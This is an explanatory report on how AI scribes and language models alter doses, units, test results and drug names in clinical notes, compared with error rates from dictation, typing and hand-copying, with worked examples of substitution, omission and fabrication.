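# Numerical and terminological fidelity of language models in clinical documentation

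## What does it mean for a note to keep its numbers and drug names right?

Clinical documentation is the written record of a patient's care, such as visit notes, shift handovers and discharge summaries. Doctors and nurses used to type or dictate nearly all of it, but language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, now write many of the first drafts. Some are part of an AI scribe, software that records and transcribes a consultation, then has the model turn the transcript into a note. Others summarise existing records. A draft can read well and still contain a dose, unit, test result or drug name that differs from what the doctor said or what the record held.

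These tools are common in 2026, though nobody has a precise count. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of US physicians surveyed reported using AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024, and 28% used it to summarise charts, up from 12%. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, belonged by June 2025 to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. That figure doesn't measure how many of their clinicians use the software.

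Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes vary widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs used a scribe in the autumn of 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from August 2025, found that 14% were current users. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market-research company, and their sample had too many young and male doctors. The other survey recruited through the website Doctors.net.uk. Neither figure is a dependable national rate. In Australia, Wisbey (2025), in *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported polls in which use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025.

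### From the consultation to the record

In an invented consultation, a doctor recommends hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, to a patient with an itchy rash. The patient is to take 25 milligrams by mouth every six hours if the itching is bad, for five days.

A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the voices and the noise of the room, which the device converts into digital data. Every later stage works only from those data, and Kuhn (2026) bases a review of how scribes work, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, on this point. If the doctor pointed to the dose on a box, or typed it into the prescribing system without saying it, the scribe would have no dose to write down.

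Speech recognition then turns the sound into text by calculating which words the signal most probably represents. When people talk fast, interrupt each other or speak over background noise, more than one sequence of words may fit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a system that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. The software must also work out who spoke, and an error there can change the meaning even when every word is correct. For example, the clinician's question "Are you still on fifty?" can be recorded as the patient's statement that they take 50 mg.

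The language model works mainly from the transcript, along with instructions about the note's format and, in some products, material from the patient's existing record. It writes the draft piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far, and it selects, shortens and rearranges the material as it writes. In this basic design, no separate step copies the "25" in the transcript into the note unchanged.

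In theory, the clinician reads and corrects the draft, then takes responsibility for its content by signing it. Wisbey quotes Rob Hosking, who chairs a technology committee of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, on how a doctor in a hurry may be tempted to import the draft straight into the record.

The signed note then becomes a source for other documents. *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) explains that the same recording can also be used to produce letters to patients and referrals to other clinicians. If the draft had 250 mg of hydroxyzine, those letters may have it too. A colleague who opens the record a year later cannot tell that the number began as a transcription error, and may have nothing to check it against. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues report that guidance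 in England recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but also removes the only evidence of what the doctor said.

### Summaries of an existing record

In the second route, a language model works from the written record rather than from audio. For a patient who has spent three weeks in hospital, it reads some or all of the progress notes, medication charts and laboratory results and produces a discharge summary, a handover or an overview for the next doctor. Speech recognition errors cannot arise at this step, and the source usually remains available for comparison.

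Summarizing a record is difficult because it may hold many similar items, such as twenty potassium results and three successive doses of the same drug. A summary can copy one of them exactly and still be wrong if it gives last Tuesday's result as today's or lists a dose that the team has since changed. Timing matters more in a record than in a single conversation, where the doctor usually mentions a dose once or twice.

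The two routes also connect. Several studies have found that notes grow longer after clinics adopt scribes, and O'Kane and colleagues expect that longer notes may push clinicians towards automatic chart summaries, which add another step where details can be lost or changed. A summary built on scribe notes also inherits their errors. If the record wrongly lists 250 mg and the summary repeats it, comparing the two will not reveal the error.

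### What has to survive

Numerical fidelity means the note gives every number with the same value, unit, time and subject as its source. Terminological fidelity means the note names the same drug, test or condition as its source, though it may use a true synonym. The source is the audio, transcript or existing patient record against which the note is checked.

A note must get seven things right in each medication line: the drug, the strength, the unit, the route (by mouth, by injection, on the skin), the frequency, the duration and, where it applies, the words "as needed". Those words are easy to overlook, but without them, optional doses are written as required ones.

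A test result has five parts: the test, the value, the unit, the time and the patient. The 2011 edition of the US federal rules for laboratories (CMS, 2011) requires each report to identify the patient and give the date, the test performed, the result and any applicable units. These rules apply to laboratories, not to people writing notes, but the reason for them also applies to notes. For example, a blood glucose of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre, the British unit, but would be a life-threatening emergency in milligrams per decilitre, the American one.

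Both definitions need some judgement in borderline cases. A note that gives 0.5 g where the doctor said 500 mg has changed the unit but not the quantity. This is strictly a departure from the source, but a harmless one, although each conversion adds a calculation that can go wrong. Some synonyms also lose information. "Acetaminophen" can safely replace "paracetamol" in any context, but replacing "OxyContin" with "oxycodone" keeps the right substance and loses the fact that OxyContin is a slow-release tablet. A note that shortens "haemoglobin A1c" to "haemoglobin" reports a different test, because haemoglobin A1c measures blood sugar over recent months, while haemoglobin alone is the protein that carries oxygen.

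### Why these items differ from ordinary prose

Most sentences contain more information than readers need to understand them. If a draft has "the patient complains of itching skin on there arms", the reader corrects the spelling without noticing. If a whole phrase is wrong, it tends to clash with the phrases around it. Paraphrasing also does little harm, since "short of breath" and "breathless" work equally well in most notes.

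Numbers lack the redundancy that helps readers catch errors in ordinary language. "Hydroxyzine 50 mg" is as grammatical and plausible as "hydroxyzine 25 mg", and no other word in the sentence depends on which is right. O'Kane and colleagues describe the same problem in dental notation, where LR6 and LL6 are the same tooth on opposite sides of the jaw and their names differ by one similar-sounding letter. Their remedy is to add redundancy by recording the tooth twice, as "LR6" and as "lower right first permanent molar". In a medication line, the nearest equivalent is the reason for the drug. A pharmacist should question "hydralazine 25 mg for itching", because hydralazine treats high blood pressure, but would probably miss the error if "for itching" were left out.

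Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, does not capture this difference. It counts the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, as a proportion of the words in a reference transcript, and gives every word the same weight. One mistake in a consultation of 1,500 words gives a rate below 0.1%, whether the word was "well" or "fifteen". Good average scores can therefore hide clinically significant errors, as O'Kane and colleagues warn.

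Language models are designed to produce fluent text, and Kuhn suggests that a note that reads as though a clinician wrote it may discourage readers from checking it as carefully as they should. A reader is more likely to question a dose that is scrawled or garbled.

### Fidelity and truth

A note can be faithful to its source and still be false. Suppose a patient says she takes 50 mg of a drug, but the box at home is marked 25 mg. A note that records "patient reports taking 50 mg" matches what she said, but the dose is wrong. The reverse also happens. If a doctor says "fifteen" but means "fifty", and the model writes the usual dose of 50 mg, the note is correct by accident but unfaithful to the audio.

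Software that replaces an unusual dose with the usual one, as in the second note, will do so for every patient. If a doctor chose the unusual dose on purpose, the patient's record will then be wrong. The replacement also hides the discrepancy from the doctor, the one person who could resolve it. A tool that keeps "fifteen" and flags it would serve the doctor better than one that silently changes it.

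Fidelity is also practical to check, because anyone with access to the source can do it without knowing what the patient actually takes. But the result depends on which source they use. In the facemask case, a language model that copied "ten minutes" from the transcript would be perfectly faithful to the transcript and badly wrong against the audio. An audit that starts from transcripts will miss every error of that kind. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) avoided the problem by fixing the source in advance. The research team turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts, had a medical resident and a researcher read them aloud to two commercial scribes, and asked the residents to look for errors in the drafts. This design is less realistic, since people reading from a script interrupt and mumble less than patients do.

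### Substitution, omission and fabrication

A substitution replaces a value with another. An omission leaves a value out. A fabrication adds a value that has no basis in the source. The invented prescription, written out in full, is "hydroxyzine 25 mg by mouth every 6 hours as needed for itching, for 5 days". Changing one thing at a time gives these drafts:

| Part | In the draft | Kind of error | If someone acts on it |
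|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | hydralazine | Substitution | The patient takes a blood-pressure drug |
| Strength | 250 mg | Substitution | Ten times the dose |
| Unit | 25 micrograms | Substitution | A thousandth of the dose |
| Route | by injection | Substitution | A needle in place of a tablet |
| Frequency | 6 times a day | Substitution | Up to 150 mg a day; the limit was 100 mg |
| Duration | no duration | Omission | No date to stop |
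| "As needed" | no such words | Omission | Four doses a day, itching or not |
| Patient | the same line, but the doctor was describing the patient's sister | Substitution of the subject | Treatment meant for someone else |
| Whole line | an added line, "cetirizine 10 mg daily" | Fabrication | A second antihistamine that nobody prescribed |

A careful pharmacist would probably query 250 mg, but six doses a day, or a line without "as needed", looks like ordinary prescribing, and only a comparison with the source would reveal the change. The two omissions also effectively substitute one treatment for another. Leaving out "as needed", for example, still produces a complete instruction, but with a different meaning.

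Researchers sort errors in other ways, which matters when comparing their results. Biro used four categories: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. One "wrong output" linked a contrast agent to the wrong test. A simple search for the right words could miss this error because it lies in how the terms are connected. O´Kane and colleagues divide errors in generated notes into hallucinations and omissions, and list the facemask error as a hallucination. By the definitions above it is a substitution, because the doctor gave a duration and the note replaced it with another. Published counts of "hallucinations" may therefore mix altered values with invented ones.

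### Two senses of "critical value"

In laboratories, "critical value" refers specifically to a test result so far from normal that it threatens the patient's life unless someone acts promptly, and for which some corrective action exists. *Critical insights*, a 2026 paper on reporting in a haematology laboratory, traces this meaning to George Lundberg in 1972. Current US federal regulations (eCFR) require the laboratory to immediately alert whoever ordered the test when a result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* notes that there is no consensus on which tests and limits to include, and that each laboratory should establish its own list.

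For a drafted note, a broader definition of a critical value is more useful, covering any number or name whose alteration could change care. This includes every dose and drug name, which a laboratory would never phone through, and normal results. Suppose a laboratory reports a potassium of 7.0 mmol/L, high enough to stop the heart, and the draft has 4.0. The laboratory's critical value is missing from the note, and a search for abnormal results would not find the error because 4.0 is normal.

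## How often did people and dictation software get doses and values wrong before language models?

People and dictation software got doses and test results wrong long before language models began drafting notes, and their error rates are the baseline for judging an AI scribe. A scribe that gets one dose in a thousand wrong could be a new hazard or an improvement, depending on the method it replaces. Researchers have measured the older methods, but mostly one at a time and with different ways of counting errors.

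### Dictated notes

In many US hospitals, doctors used to dictate a note after seeing the patient. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional medical transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured the errors at each step. They randomly sampled 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two health systems, in Boston and Colorado, which used the same company's software. The sample included 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operation notes.

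A pharmacy or medical student, working under two practising physicians, made a new transcript of each recording, replaying the audio at different speeds and checking the patient's record when the sound was unclear. Two annotators then compared the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note with this transcript and marked every difference. They labelled each error by form (such as insertion, deletion or wrong number) and by content (such as medication, diagnosis or laboratory test). Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care. This definition is broad because it includes indirect effects through billing or litigation.

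| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |
| Errors in a number | 214 | 12 | 10 |
| Errors in a drug name or dose | 186 | 15 | 6 |

A wrong dose can appear in both of the last two rows. Transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and doctors removed about half of what remained. Doctors reduced errors in drug names and doses from 15 to 6, but errors in numbers generally only from 12 to 10. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if readers have little reason to suspect a wrong number.

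Some errors were easier to notice than others. The software turned a thyroid test result of 26.7 into "22nd 6.7", which is obviously garbled. It also turned a 17-year-old patient into a 70-year-old, which a reader would notice only if something else in the note indicated the patient's age. One doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, at 5 mg every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the doctor signed the note. A patient who followed the signed version would take 30 mg a day even when not in pain.

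Zhou and colleagues also found signs that some doctors barely read what they signed. Transcriptionists leave a conspicuous blank where they cannot make out the recording, and 16 signed notes still contained one. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

The true error counts were probably somewhat higher. In the 33 notes that both annotators marked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary English. The students also consulted the transcriptionist's version while preparing their own and may have repeated some of its mistakes.

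People sometimes misquote these results. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, a review for clinicians, gives seven errors per 100 words and one clinically significant error every 250 words as rates for electronic records, but those figures match the software's uncorrected drafts. In the signed notes, a clinically significant error occurred about once in 5,200 words, and 8% of notes contained at least one.

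A fair comparison matches signed AI notes with signed dictated notes, and AI drafts with raw dictation drafts. But transcriptionists did most of the correcting in 2016, and the usual AI scribe workflow doesn't include them. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals shifted all the editing to doctors who lacked the time for it.

### Typing and handwriting

Typed notes also contain errors. Zhou and colleagues cite their own earlier finding of 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, slightly above the rate in signed dictated notes. *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* (Avendano, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies with conflicting results on whether typing or dictation produces more errors. In one, by Blackley and colleagues, typed notes averaged 2.9 uncorrected errors and dictated notes 1.5, even though the dictated notes were much longer.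 Most of the typing errors were minor misspellings. In another, Hodgson and colleagues randomly assigned documentation tasks to 35 emergency clinicians to complete with either speech recognition or a keyboard and mouse. Speech recognition was slower and produced more errors, including some that could have harmed a patient. The researchers revised the software and the record system, repeated the experiment, and got the same result.

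The type of error matters as much as the error rate. Typing errors are often non-words that a spellchecker can catch, but speech recognition errors are usually real words or well-formed numbers, which it is likely to miss.

In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022) asked 70 nurses in three Iranian hospitals to produce the same admission notes by hand and with two speech programs. The handwritten notes averaged 0.04 errors, against 6.8 and 4.6 for the programs. After the nurses corrected the software's text, the averages fell to 0.35 and 0.12. However, the programs were general-purpose Persian software with little medical vocabulary. The researchers also counted only misspelled, missing and added words, so a wrong blood pressure written by hand would probably not have counted as an error.

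### Results copied by hand

Researchers need an independent record of the correct values to find errors. Blood glucose meters provide one because they store every reading that a nurse or technician copies.

*Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing* (Mays and Mathias, 2019) compared 6,930 glucose results typed by 506 staff with the same results sent to the record automatically by the meters. The results came from 60 outpatient clinics of two US academic medical centres between 2015 and 2017, where a billing problem had led the clinics to have staff retype them. The typed and automatic results differed in 260 pairs (3.7%). In 37 of these the typed value was wrong by more than 20%, and another 37 typed entries contained non-numeric characters, which the system had accepted.

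Typical digit errors were dropping a digit, adding one or swapping two, so that 153 might become 53, 1553 or 513. In five cases clinicians put the wrong value in their own notes, although the same record showed the correct one. Only one clinician recorded suspecting an error, in a reading of 13 mg/dL from a patient who had no symptoms. The true value was 132 mg/dL. Mays and Mathias found no apparent harm from any of the errors they reviewed, but the records also contained the automatic results, which made harm less likely than in a clinic that relied on typing alone.

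Hospital wards did worse. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) examined a Melbourne hospital during a period in 2019 when nurses still wrote glucose readings on paper. The meters also uploaded the readings to a server, but no one used it for treatment decisions. Of 4,391 readings, 13% were wrong on the chart and another 7.4% were missing. About half of the wrong values were off by 0.4 mmol/L or more, which the researchers considered potentially significant. The recorded times were off by more than five minutes for 36% of readings, which matters because staff judge a glucose reading against when the patient last had insulin. The researchers suggest that nurses often filled in the chart later because other teams had taken it away.

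They also found that 41% of the blood ketone results were missing. All the missing results were normal, so nurses had probably chosen not to write them down. Counting every missing value as an error would therefore overstate the error rate.

Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019), in *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, traced copying errors in blood glucose results through to insulin doses in a Texas intensive care unit. Technicians wrote each result in a paper log, and nurses entered it in the electronic chart from the log, the meter or what the technician told them. The log was wrong for 2.2% of the results written in it and the electronic chart for 8.1%. Most of the errors were too small to matter, but 30, roughly one in ten, led a nurse to give the wrong dose of insulin, from 10 units too little to 3 units too much. These mistakes affected 25 of the 234 patients.

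Error rates in other settings fall in a similar range. Mays and Mathias cite rates from 1.14% for clerical errors in a laboratory to 10.2% for vaccination records at a children's clinic. *Data quality associated with handwritten laboratory test requests* audited handwritten requests that had been typed into a computer and found errors in 10% of them.

Doctors can still misreport laboratory values that are copied into their notes automatically. Mays and Mathias describe a study of intensive care rounds by Artis and colleagues, in which trainee doctors miscommunicated 38.9% of the laboratory data even though their printed notes already contained the values. Most of the errors were omitted or outdated results, and only 1% were transcription mistakes.

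### Where in the process doses go wrong

In a hospital, a doctor prescribes a drug, someone may transcribe the order onto a medication chart, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse administers it. In the early 1990s David Bates, Lucian Leape and others in Boston studied at which of these steps errors arise.

In 1993 the Boston group studied 4,031 adult admissions to two hospitals by prompting staff to report problems and reviewing patients' charts. *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), a US review by the Institute of Medicine, reports that drugs injured patients in 6.5 of every 100 admissions and that the researchers judged 28% of these injuries preventable. Per 1,000 admissions, the review attributes 3.9 preventable injuries to prescribing, 2.1 to administration and 1.1 to dispensing, with no separate figure for transcribing. These add up to about 7, but 28% of 6.5 per 100 is about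 18 per 1,000. The stage figures are therefore incomplete, and more useful for ranking the stages than for estimating how many injuries each caused.

Incident reports rank prescribing and administration errors differently than chart reviews do. In Norway, *Severe and fatal medication errors in hospitals* covered 3,372 medication errors from 2016 and 2017, of which 68% arose in administration and 24% in prescribing. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, because chart reviewers find bad prescriptions that no one reported, whereas a nurse who gives the wrong dose usually has a specific event to report.

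A wrong dose in a visit note enters this sequence early, when another clinician relies on the note to write a prescription. Pharmacists and nurses can then stop it, but only if the dose looks wrong for the patient.

### Tenfold errors and the notation behind them

A tenfold error is a dose ten times too high or too low, usually because of a misplaced decimal point or an added or dropped zero. The risk is highest in children, whose doses often depend on weight. Timothy Lesar, a hospital pharmacist in Albany, New York, reviewed 200 medication orders that involved a dose calculation. There were 4.94 errors per 1,000 patient-days in children and 0.13 in adults. Misplaced decimal points accounted for 27.9% of the children's errors, and failure to divide a daily total into separate doses accounted for 16.3%.

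Doherty and McDonnell searched five years of voluntary reports at a children's hospital and found 252 tenfold dose errors among 6,643 medication reports. Morphine was the drug most often involved, and 22 of the errors harmed a child. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012), almost 30% of the 252 errors were underdoses, which can leave pain or an infection untreated. The errors arose at every stage from prescribing to monitoring. Paper orders often contributed, but almost as many errors got through computerised ordering.

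Dose errors still happen with electronic prescribing. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2021 English investigation in which a junior doctor used an electronic prescribing system and a child received, over three days, five doses of dalteparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, each ten times the intended amount.

At least one patient has died from a tenfold dose error in a dictated document. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a US lawsuit in which an outside transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8 in a discharge summary. The court awarded the patient's family $140 million.

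Certain ways of writing a dose make these errors more likely:

| Written | Easily read as | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mg | 20 mg | 2 mg |
| .5 mg | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| 10U | 100 | 10 units |
| propranolol10mg | propranolol 110 mg | propranolol 10 mg |
| 72.2 mg | 722 mg | 72 mg, if the fraction makes no difference |

Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Overdoses* (2007) calls the "U" for units probably the most common and dangerous cause of tenfold overdoses, and notes that it has led to fatal insulin overdoses. A trailing zero, as in "2.0", or a missing leading zero, as in ".5", also multiplies the dose by ten if the reader misses the decimal point. Pharmacy Times' *Let's Get to the Point!* (2004) explains that decimal points disappear easily on faxes, carbon copies and lined paper. The American Academy of Family Physicians also advises prescribers to use a leading zero and avoid a trailing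 one. Changing the unit can remove the decimal, and Pharmacy Times recommends micrograms for any strength below 1 mg. In its example, when warnings stopped initial orders above 200 micrograms for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the right dose was almost always 25 or 50 micrograms, but the order was for 250 or 500.

The evidence for these rules is mostly cases and a plausible mechanism. Doherty and McDonnell found that decimal points and zeros often contributed to tenfold errors, which supports the rules, but they did not test how many errors the rules prevent. Better notation cannot fix a wrong calculation or a wrongly programmed infusion pump, the two leading sources of error in their reports. It also does not help with speech, where "eighteen" can sound like "eighty", though reading an order back digit by digit may help.

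The rules apply to notes as well as prescriptions. If a doctor says "two milligrams" and the draft has "2.0 mg", the draft matches what the doctor said but is easier to misread as 20 mg.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

These rates can't be compared directly because each has a different denominator. Zhou and colleagues divided errors by words, Mays and Mathias by test results, and Doherty and McDonnell by days that patients spent in hospital. In *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, Ashcroft, Lewis and Tully (2015) divided by medication orders. They found errors in 8.8% of more than 120,000 orders at 20 UK hospitals, though many of the errors were minor.

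Two studies with the same denominator can report different error rates because they looked for errors in different ways. The Institute of Medicine lists 2.87 prescribing errors per 1,000 orders when pharmacists reviewed the written orders, and 53 per 1,000 when researchers also prompted staff for reports and read the charts. Voluntary reports capture fewer still. The 252 tenfold errors that Doherty and McDonnell found amount to about one a week. By contrast, in Drug Topics' *Tenfold errors can lead to tragedy* (2006), Lesar said his hospital dealt with potential tenfold errors every day, sometimes twice a day, and caught most of them.

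Dictation can be roughly compared with copying by hand, but this takes an assumption because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of their 110,180 words were numbers. If one word in twenty was a number, or about 5,500 in all, 3.9% of the numbers in the software's drafts would have been wrong, close to the 3.7% for typed glucose results. In the signed notes, 0.2% would have been wrong. If only one word in fifty was a number, the figures would be 9.7% and 0.5%. On either assumption, the signed dictated notes had a lower rate of wrong numbers than the glucose readings that staff copied.

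That advantage is partly due to what each study used as its reference. Zhou and colleagues compared each note with what the doctor said, while the glucose studies compared each entry with what the meter measured. If a doctor misread a result of 132 as 123 and dictated "123" clearly, the dictation study would not count the misreading as an error.

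## How does a language model come to change a dose, a unit or a test result?

Either the speech recognition or the language model in an AI scribe can change a spoken number, and the finished draft rarely shows which one did. Many of the cases in this section come from *One note in three*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the notes with reference transcripts.

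### Speech recognition mishears the number

Tan, Braun and Orăsan (2025) describe a misheard unit in *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*. A speaker playing a kidney specialist prescribed 60 mg of prednisone, a steroid, daily, and the speech recognition software transcribed the dose as "60 minutes daily". A trainee interpreter who could see the transcript repeated the mistake in Chinese. In another run, ChatGPT's summary of the faulty transcript gave the dose as "60 mg".

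ChatGPT had no access to the recording, so it must have inferred the unit from the surrounding words. It could do this because prednisone is not dosed in minutes. It could not have detected a wrong but ordinary dose, such as 50 mg, in the same way.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how background noise affects speech recognition and the language model that works from the transcript. They mixed noise at several levels into 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio, and ran every version through the same speech recogniser and language model. In one noisy transcript, a patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before becoming breathless was recorded as managing only "three or four steps". In another, pain that had been intense for two hours was recorded as lasting two days. Both errors read naturally and would change how urgently a doctor responds.

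The word error rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.3% at the mildest level of steady noise, such as the hum of an office or café, but the share of outputs rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. A second language model rated the outputs against a physician-checked reference and counted missed symptoms and lost negations as well as wrong numbers, so these figures don't give a rate for numerical errors. Background speech had a larger effect than steady noise, raising the unsafe share to 66.9% at its mildest level. In one noisy transcript, the software added "I take Metformin", although the patient had not mentioned this diabetes drug.

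### How a number reaches the model

Before a language model processes a transcript, software splits the text into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), model families split numbers in two main ways. Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

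| Number in the text | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2, 5 | 25 |
| 250 | 2, 5, 0 | 250 |
| 7.7 | 7, point, 7 | 7, point, 7 |
| 4000 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 400, 0 |

When a tokenizer gives each digit its own token, a tenfold error can be a single extra token. When it groups digits together, "25" and "250" are two different tokens, and the model has to learn from its training text that one quantity is ten times the other.

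Splitting numbers this way makes it harder for a model to compare them or do arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The pieces after the decimal point are often "11" and "9", and 11 is the larger whole number. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites evidence that splitting long numbers into groups of three from the left makes arithmetic less accurate.

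The choice of convention is only part of the explanation. *MoMaTune* (2026) measured how strongly seven models respond internally to differences of scale. Inputs that differed a thousandfold produced ratios of only 1.12 to 2.14, and the results for the two conventions overlapped completely. A model's internal signal need not grow in proportion to the number, but ratios this small suggest that a tenfold dose may not stand out to a model as it would to a pharmacist.

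### Copying a number

Copying should be easier than arithmetic, because the model just reproduces tokens in order, but it first has to find the right place to copy from. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that models search the earlier text for a stretch resembling what they have just written, then continue with whatever came next. This works well if the drug appears once in the transcript, followed by its dose. In a long hospital record, the words around different potassium results may be nearly identical, so the model may copy the wrong one.

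Wen and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked the models to copy strings of two symbols, about 130 to 4,000 tokens long, and to reformat lists of measurements. All three failed on a substantial share of the inputs, often getting well under half of the longer ones right. The more exact repetition a string contained, the less accurately they copied it. Because the researchers deliberately chose long, repetitive strings, the results are weak evidence about one dose in a short consultation, but more relevant to a long table of similar readings.

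Other tests suggest that length matters. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), several models copied lists of 100 numbers almost perfectly, but none produced a complete copy of a list of 300 or 500. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that copying stayed perfect at lengths where the same models could no longer count the items, but collapsed at greater lengths.

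A number's position can also mislead a model. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) planted a wrong number at the end of worked arithmetic solutions, and two small models gave it as their answer 87% to 95% of the time. They were choosing a number largely by its position. Consultations contain many numbers that a model should ignore, such as last year's dose or one the doctor mentions and then rejects. Fox and colleagues found a closely similar error involving a device. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the idea and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

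### Shortening drops a factor

A note is much shorter than the conversation behind it, so the model has to leave most of the words out. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and called this "the full dose". The note had 500 mg up to four times daily. A daily dose is the product of three numbers:

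- Spoken: 2 tablets × 500 mg × 4 times a day = 4,000 mg
- In the note: 1 tablet × 500 mg × 4 times a day = 2,000 mg

The note omitted only the word "two", but this halved the maximum dose it gave for the patient. Both remaining numbers matched the consultation, so checking each one against the transcript would not reveal the error. A patient who followed the note might remain in pain.

### A value drifts

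Another patient in the audit recalled a haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) of about 7.7%, but the note recorded 7.0%. Doctors commonly aim for 7% when treating diabetes, so the change could make a patient who may need more treatment look well controlled. The note also presented the figure as definite, although the patient had recalled it only approximately.

The language model may have changed 7.7 to 7.0 because models favour common continuations and 7.0 may be the more common value, or the scribe may have misheard "seven point seven" in the audio. The paracetamol case is equally uncertain, because the same product wrote that note. Comparing a finished note with a reference transcript shows that a value changed, but only the scribe's own transcript could show whether it changed during transcription or when the note was written.

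### A value gains false authority

In a third consultation, a patient reported taking their own temperature at home and getting 37°C. The scribe entered 13.7°C among the vital signs, where readers expect measurements taken by staff. A reader would probably notice that the number is implausible, but it is much harder to notice that a home reading has been recorded as a staff measurement. Even if the scribe had entered 37°C correctly, it would have looked like a clinician's own reading in that section.

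Notes can make plans look like completed actions in the same way. Fox and colleagues found an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, noted as performed when the practice had not yet booked it, and a choice between two antibiotics listed as two prescriptions. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes similar errors in summaries of calls about patients having a major heart attack. Several times, the referring doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. Even if the drug name and dose are correct, the receiving team could then withhold the drug because they believe the patient has already had it.

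### The right value in the wrong place

A model can also copy a value exactly but attach it to the wrong date, test or person. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a model working from instructions alone sometimes presented earlier test results as results from the current visit, and long-standing conditions as new complaints. An old normal result could falsely reassure a doctor about today's symptoms. Giving the model worked examples substantially reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

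Language models often get dates wrong. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a model turned 52 mental health notes into timelines, and human reviewers found 608 dating errors across 50 of them. Many were labelling errors, including 175 cases in which the model gave a date label tied to the admission to something that was true before it, such as a drug the patient was already taking. This is less serious than moving a test result to another day, but it can still make an old treatment look new.

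A model can also assign a value or diagnosis to the wrong person. Fox and colleagues describe a note that recorded a maternal grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's, which could change an estimate of the patient's own risk because the mother is a closer relative. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had corrected drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's, and one that included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy after a nurse came into the room. Other people in the room make it harder for a scribe to tell who is speaking and about whom.

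### A value that nobody recorded

Sometimes a model supplies a value that is missing from the source. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a patient said a pain had started yesterday, and the note dated its onset to mid-morning on August 9, 2026. The software had apparently counted back from the day the researchers played the recording. A scribe in a clinic knows the date of the visit and can reasonably work out what "yesterday" means, but nobody had mentioned the time of day. In another case, "last December" became December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given.

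Missing audio can have the same effect. One patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so the invented allergy could have led someone to withhold it. The products in the audit had no access to patient records, which might have supplied some of the missing details.

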